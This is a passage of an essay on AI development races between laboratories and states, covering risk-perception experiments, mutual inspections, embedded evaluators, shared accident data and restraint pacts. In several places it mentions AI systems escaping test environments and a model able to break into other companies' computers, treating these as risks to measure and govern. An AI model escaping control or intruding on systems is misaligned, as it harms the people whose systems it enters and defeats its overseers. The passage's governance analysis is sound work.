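Bias may still have played a part. In a survey after the race, Fernández Domingos and Han asked players to explain their choices and whether they had expected their competitor to play safe or unsafe more often, but they didn't ask how likely players thought a setback was. Someone can read "40%" on a screen and still feel lucky. The similar results at 60% and 90% might mean that many players paid little attention to the figure. A setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment can't show whether a shared danger would have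 united the players.

A variation could test the fourth step of the argument directly. Researchers could hide the true risks, let players estimate the danger of their own and their rival's development from a few clues, and then show half of them the true risks. The setback would have to harm both players, as an escaped AI would. If the players who saw the true risks made fewer unsafe choices than the others, misjudging the danger would have caused part of the race.

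### Inspections that work on biased rivals

It might be possible to make leaders less biased. The short training did this for some of Friedman's officials, but the gain was modest. Other remedies could work even if both sides keep their biases.

In a matched inspection, each side opens the same kinds of sites to the other, so neither has to go first. Suppose these inspections make cheating harder and so reduce the danger of a pause from 12% to 8%. A's managers still put the danger at 5% for their own system and 30% for B's, and they still expect to win 80% of the time. They therefore still put the danger of racing at 10%, so the pause now looks safer to them.

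Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could check compliance with a ban on superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centers that are hard to hide. They also suggest outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into computer chips. They concede that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

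The main obstacle is that inspectors may learn too much. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman propose keeping the computers that train the most powerful systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

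Governments have made little progress toward such an arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement and described the races between companies and between superpowers as barely controlled.

Inspecting a rival's safeguards is different from checking that it has paused, and it can backfire. If inspectors convinced A's managers that B's danger is 20% instead of 30%, a race with an 80% chance of winning would look 8% dangerous to them instead of 10%. Their view of B would be more accurate, but they would be keener to race. They also need someone to correct their opinion of their own system.

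### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Embedded outside evaluators work inside a laboratory but for an independent organization, and they see unreleased models, test results and records of accidents. If one organization placed evaluators in two rival laboratories, it could judge both by the same standard.

Its reports could make the pause look as safe as the race by correcting only a fifth of the managers' bias. A's managers would then put the risk from their own system at 8% instead of 5%, and the risk from B's at 28% instead of 30%. At an 80% chance of winning, racing would seem to them to carry a 12% risk, the same as the original pause. Any further correction would make the pause look better.

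Managers might still explain away an unwelcome report, as people often do with their own failures. The two laboratories could guard against this by agreeing in advance on the consequences of each finding. For example, a model that escaped its test environment might have to wait three months before release, whatever its developer thought had caused the escape. It would also help if the evaluators' pay and access didn't depend on the laboratory's goodwill, since people who work for an industry may come to share its view of the risks.

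Parts of this already exist, such as Gray Swan's shared tests and METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But testing a finished model or investigating a past incident gives outsiders less influence than working inside a laboratory while it decides whether to continue. The companies kept competing after both, and in late November 2026 Amodei was still suggesting that Congress require independent audits.

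Laboratories could also pool data on accidents and near misses. As calculated earlier, it takes 29 laboratory-years without an escape to cast real doubt on a yearly risk of 10%. Five laboratories together would reach that total in less than six years, and near misses would add up faster. An outside group could classify every accident by the same standard, so that a misconfigured test wouldn't count as bad luck at one company and negligence at another.

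The first company to share its accidents will probably look the most dangerous, which gives every company a reason to wait. Much of that problem would go away if they all shared at the same time. In 2026 several developers published reports on their own accidents. These reports are better than nothing, but they are a poor basis for comparing the developers because each one chose what to describe and how.

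### What rivals should not share

More information isn't always safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, what the teams know about each other's capabilities changes how much safety they give up. For two teams with μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
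| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a strong team that sees a competitor close behind. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also describes an opposing effect of learning about a rival's capabilities, in which states that discover they are far apart compete less. Which effect is stronger may depend on how close the race really is.

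Inspectors should therefore report on safeguards and on whether each side is keeping its promises, and say as little as possible about progress. This is hard, because an evaluator who warns that a model can break into other companies' computers also tells the developer's rivals how capable the model is.

### Making restraint pay

Some proposals change the rewards. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technological rivalry, analyses a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain by keeping the pact, so nobody has to enforce it. A's managers could keep it even if they still believed that their safeguards were the best in the world.

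The bargain may be easiest when the rivals are not bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one isn't very capable, the trailing one won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. For races between companies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

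Anthropic has adopted something close to a conditional commitment. According to Daily Sabah, the company split its guidelines into two columns in February 2026. One lists what it will avoid even if others don't, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't promise to avoid alone. Katzke and Futerman describe how one side can end a trust dilemma by binding itself to hold back if the other does. The second column is not a binding promise of this kind, so a rival that held back would have no guarantee that Anthropic would follow.
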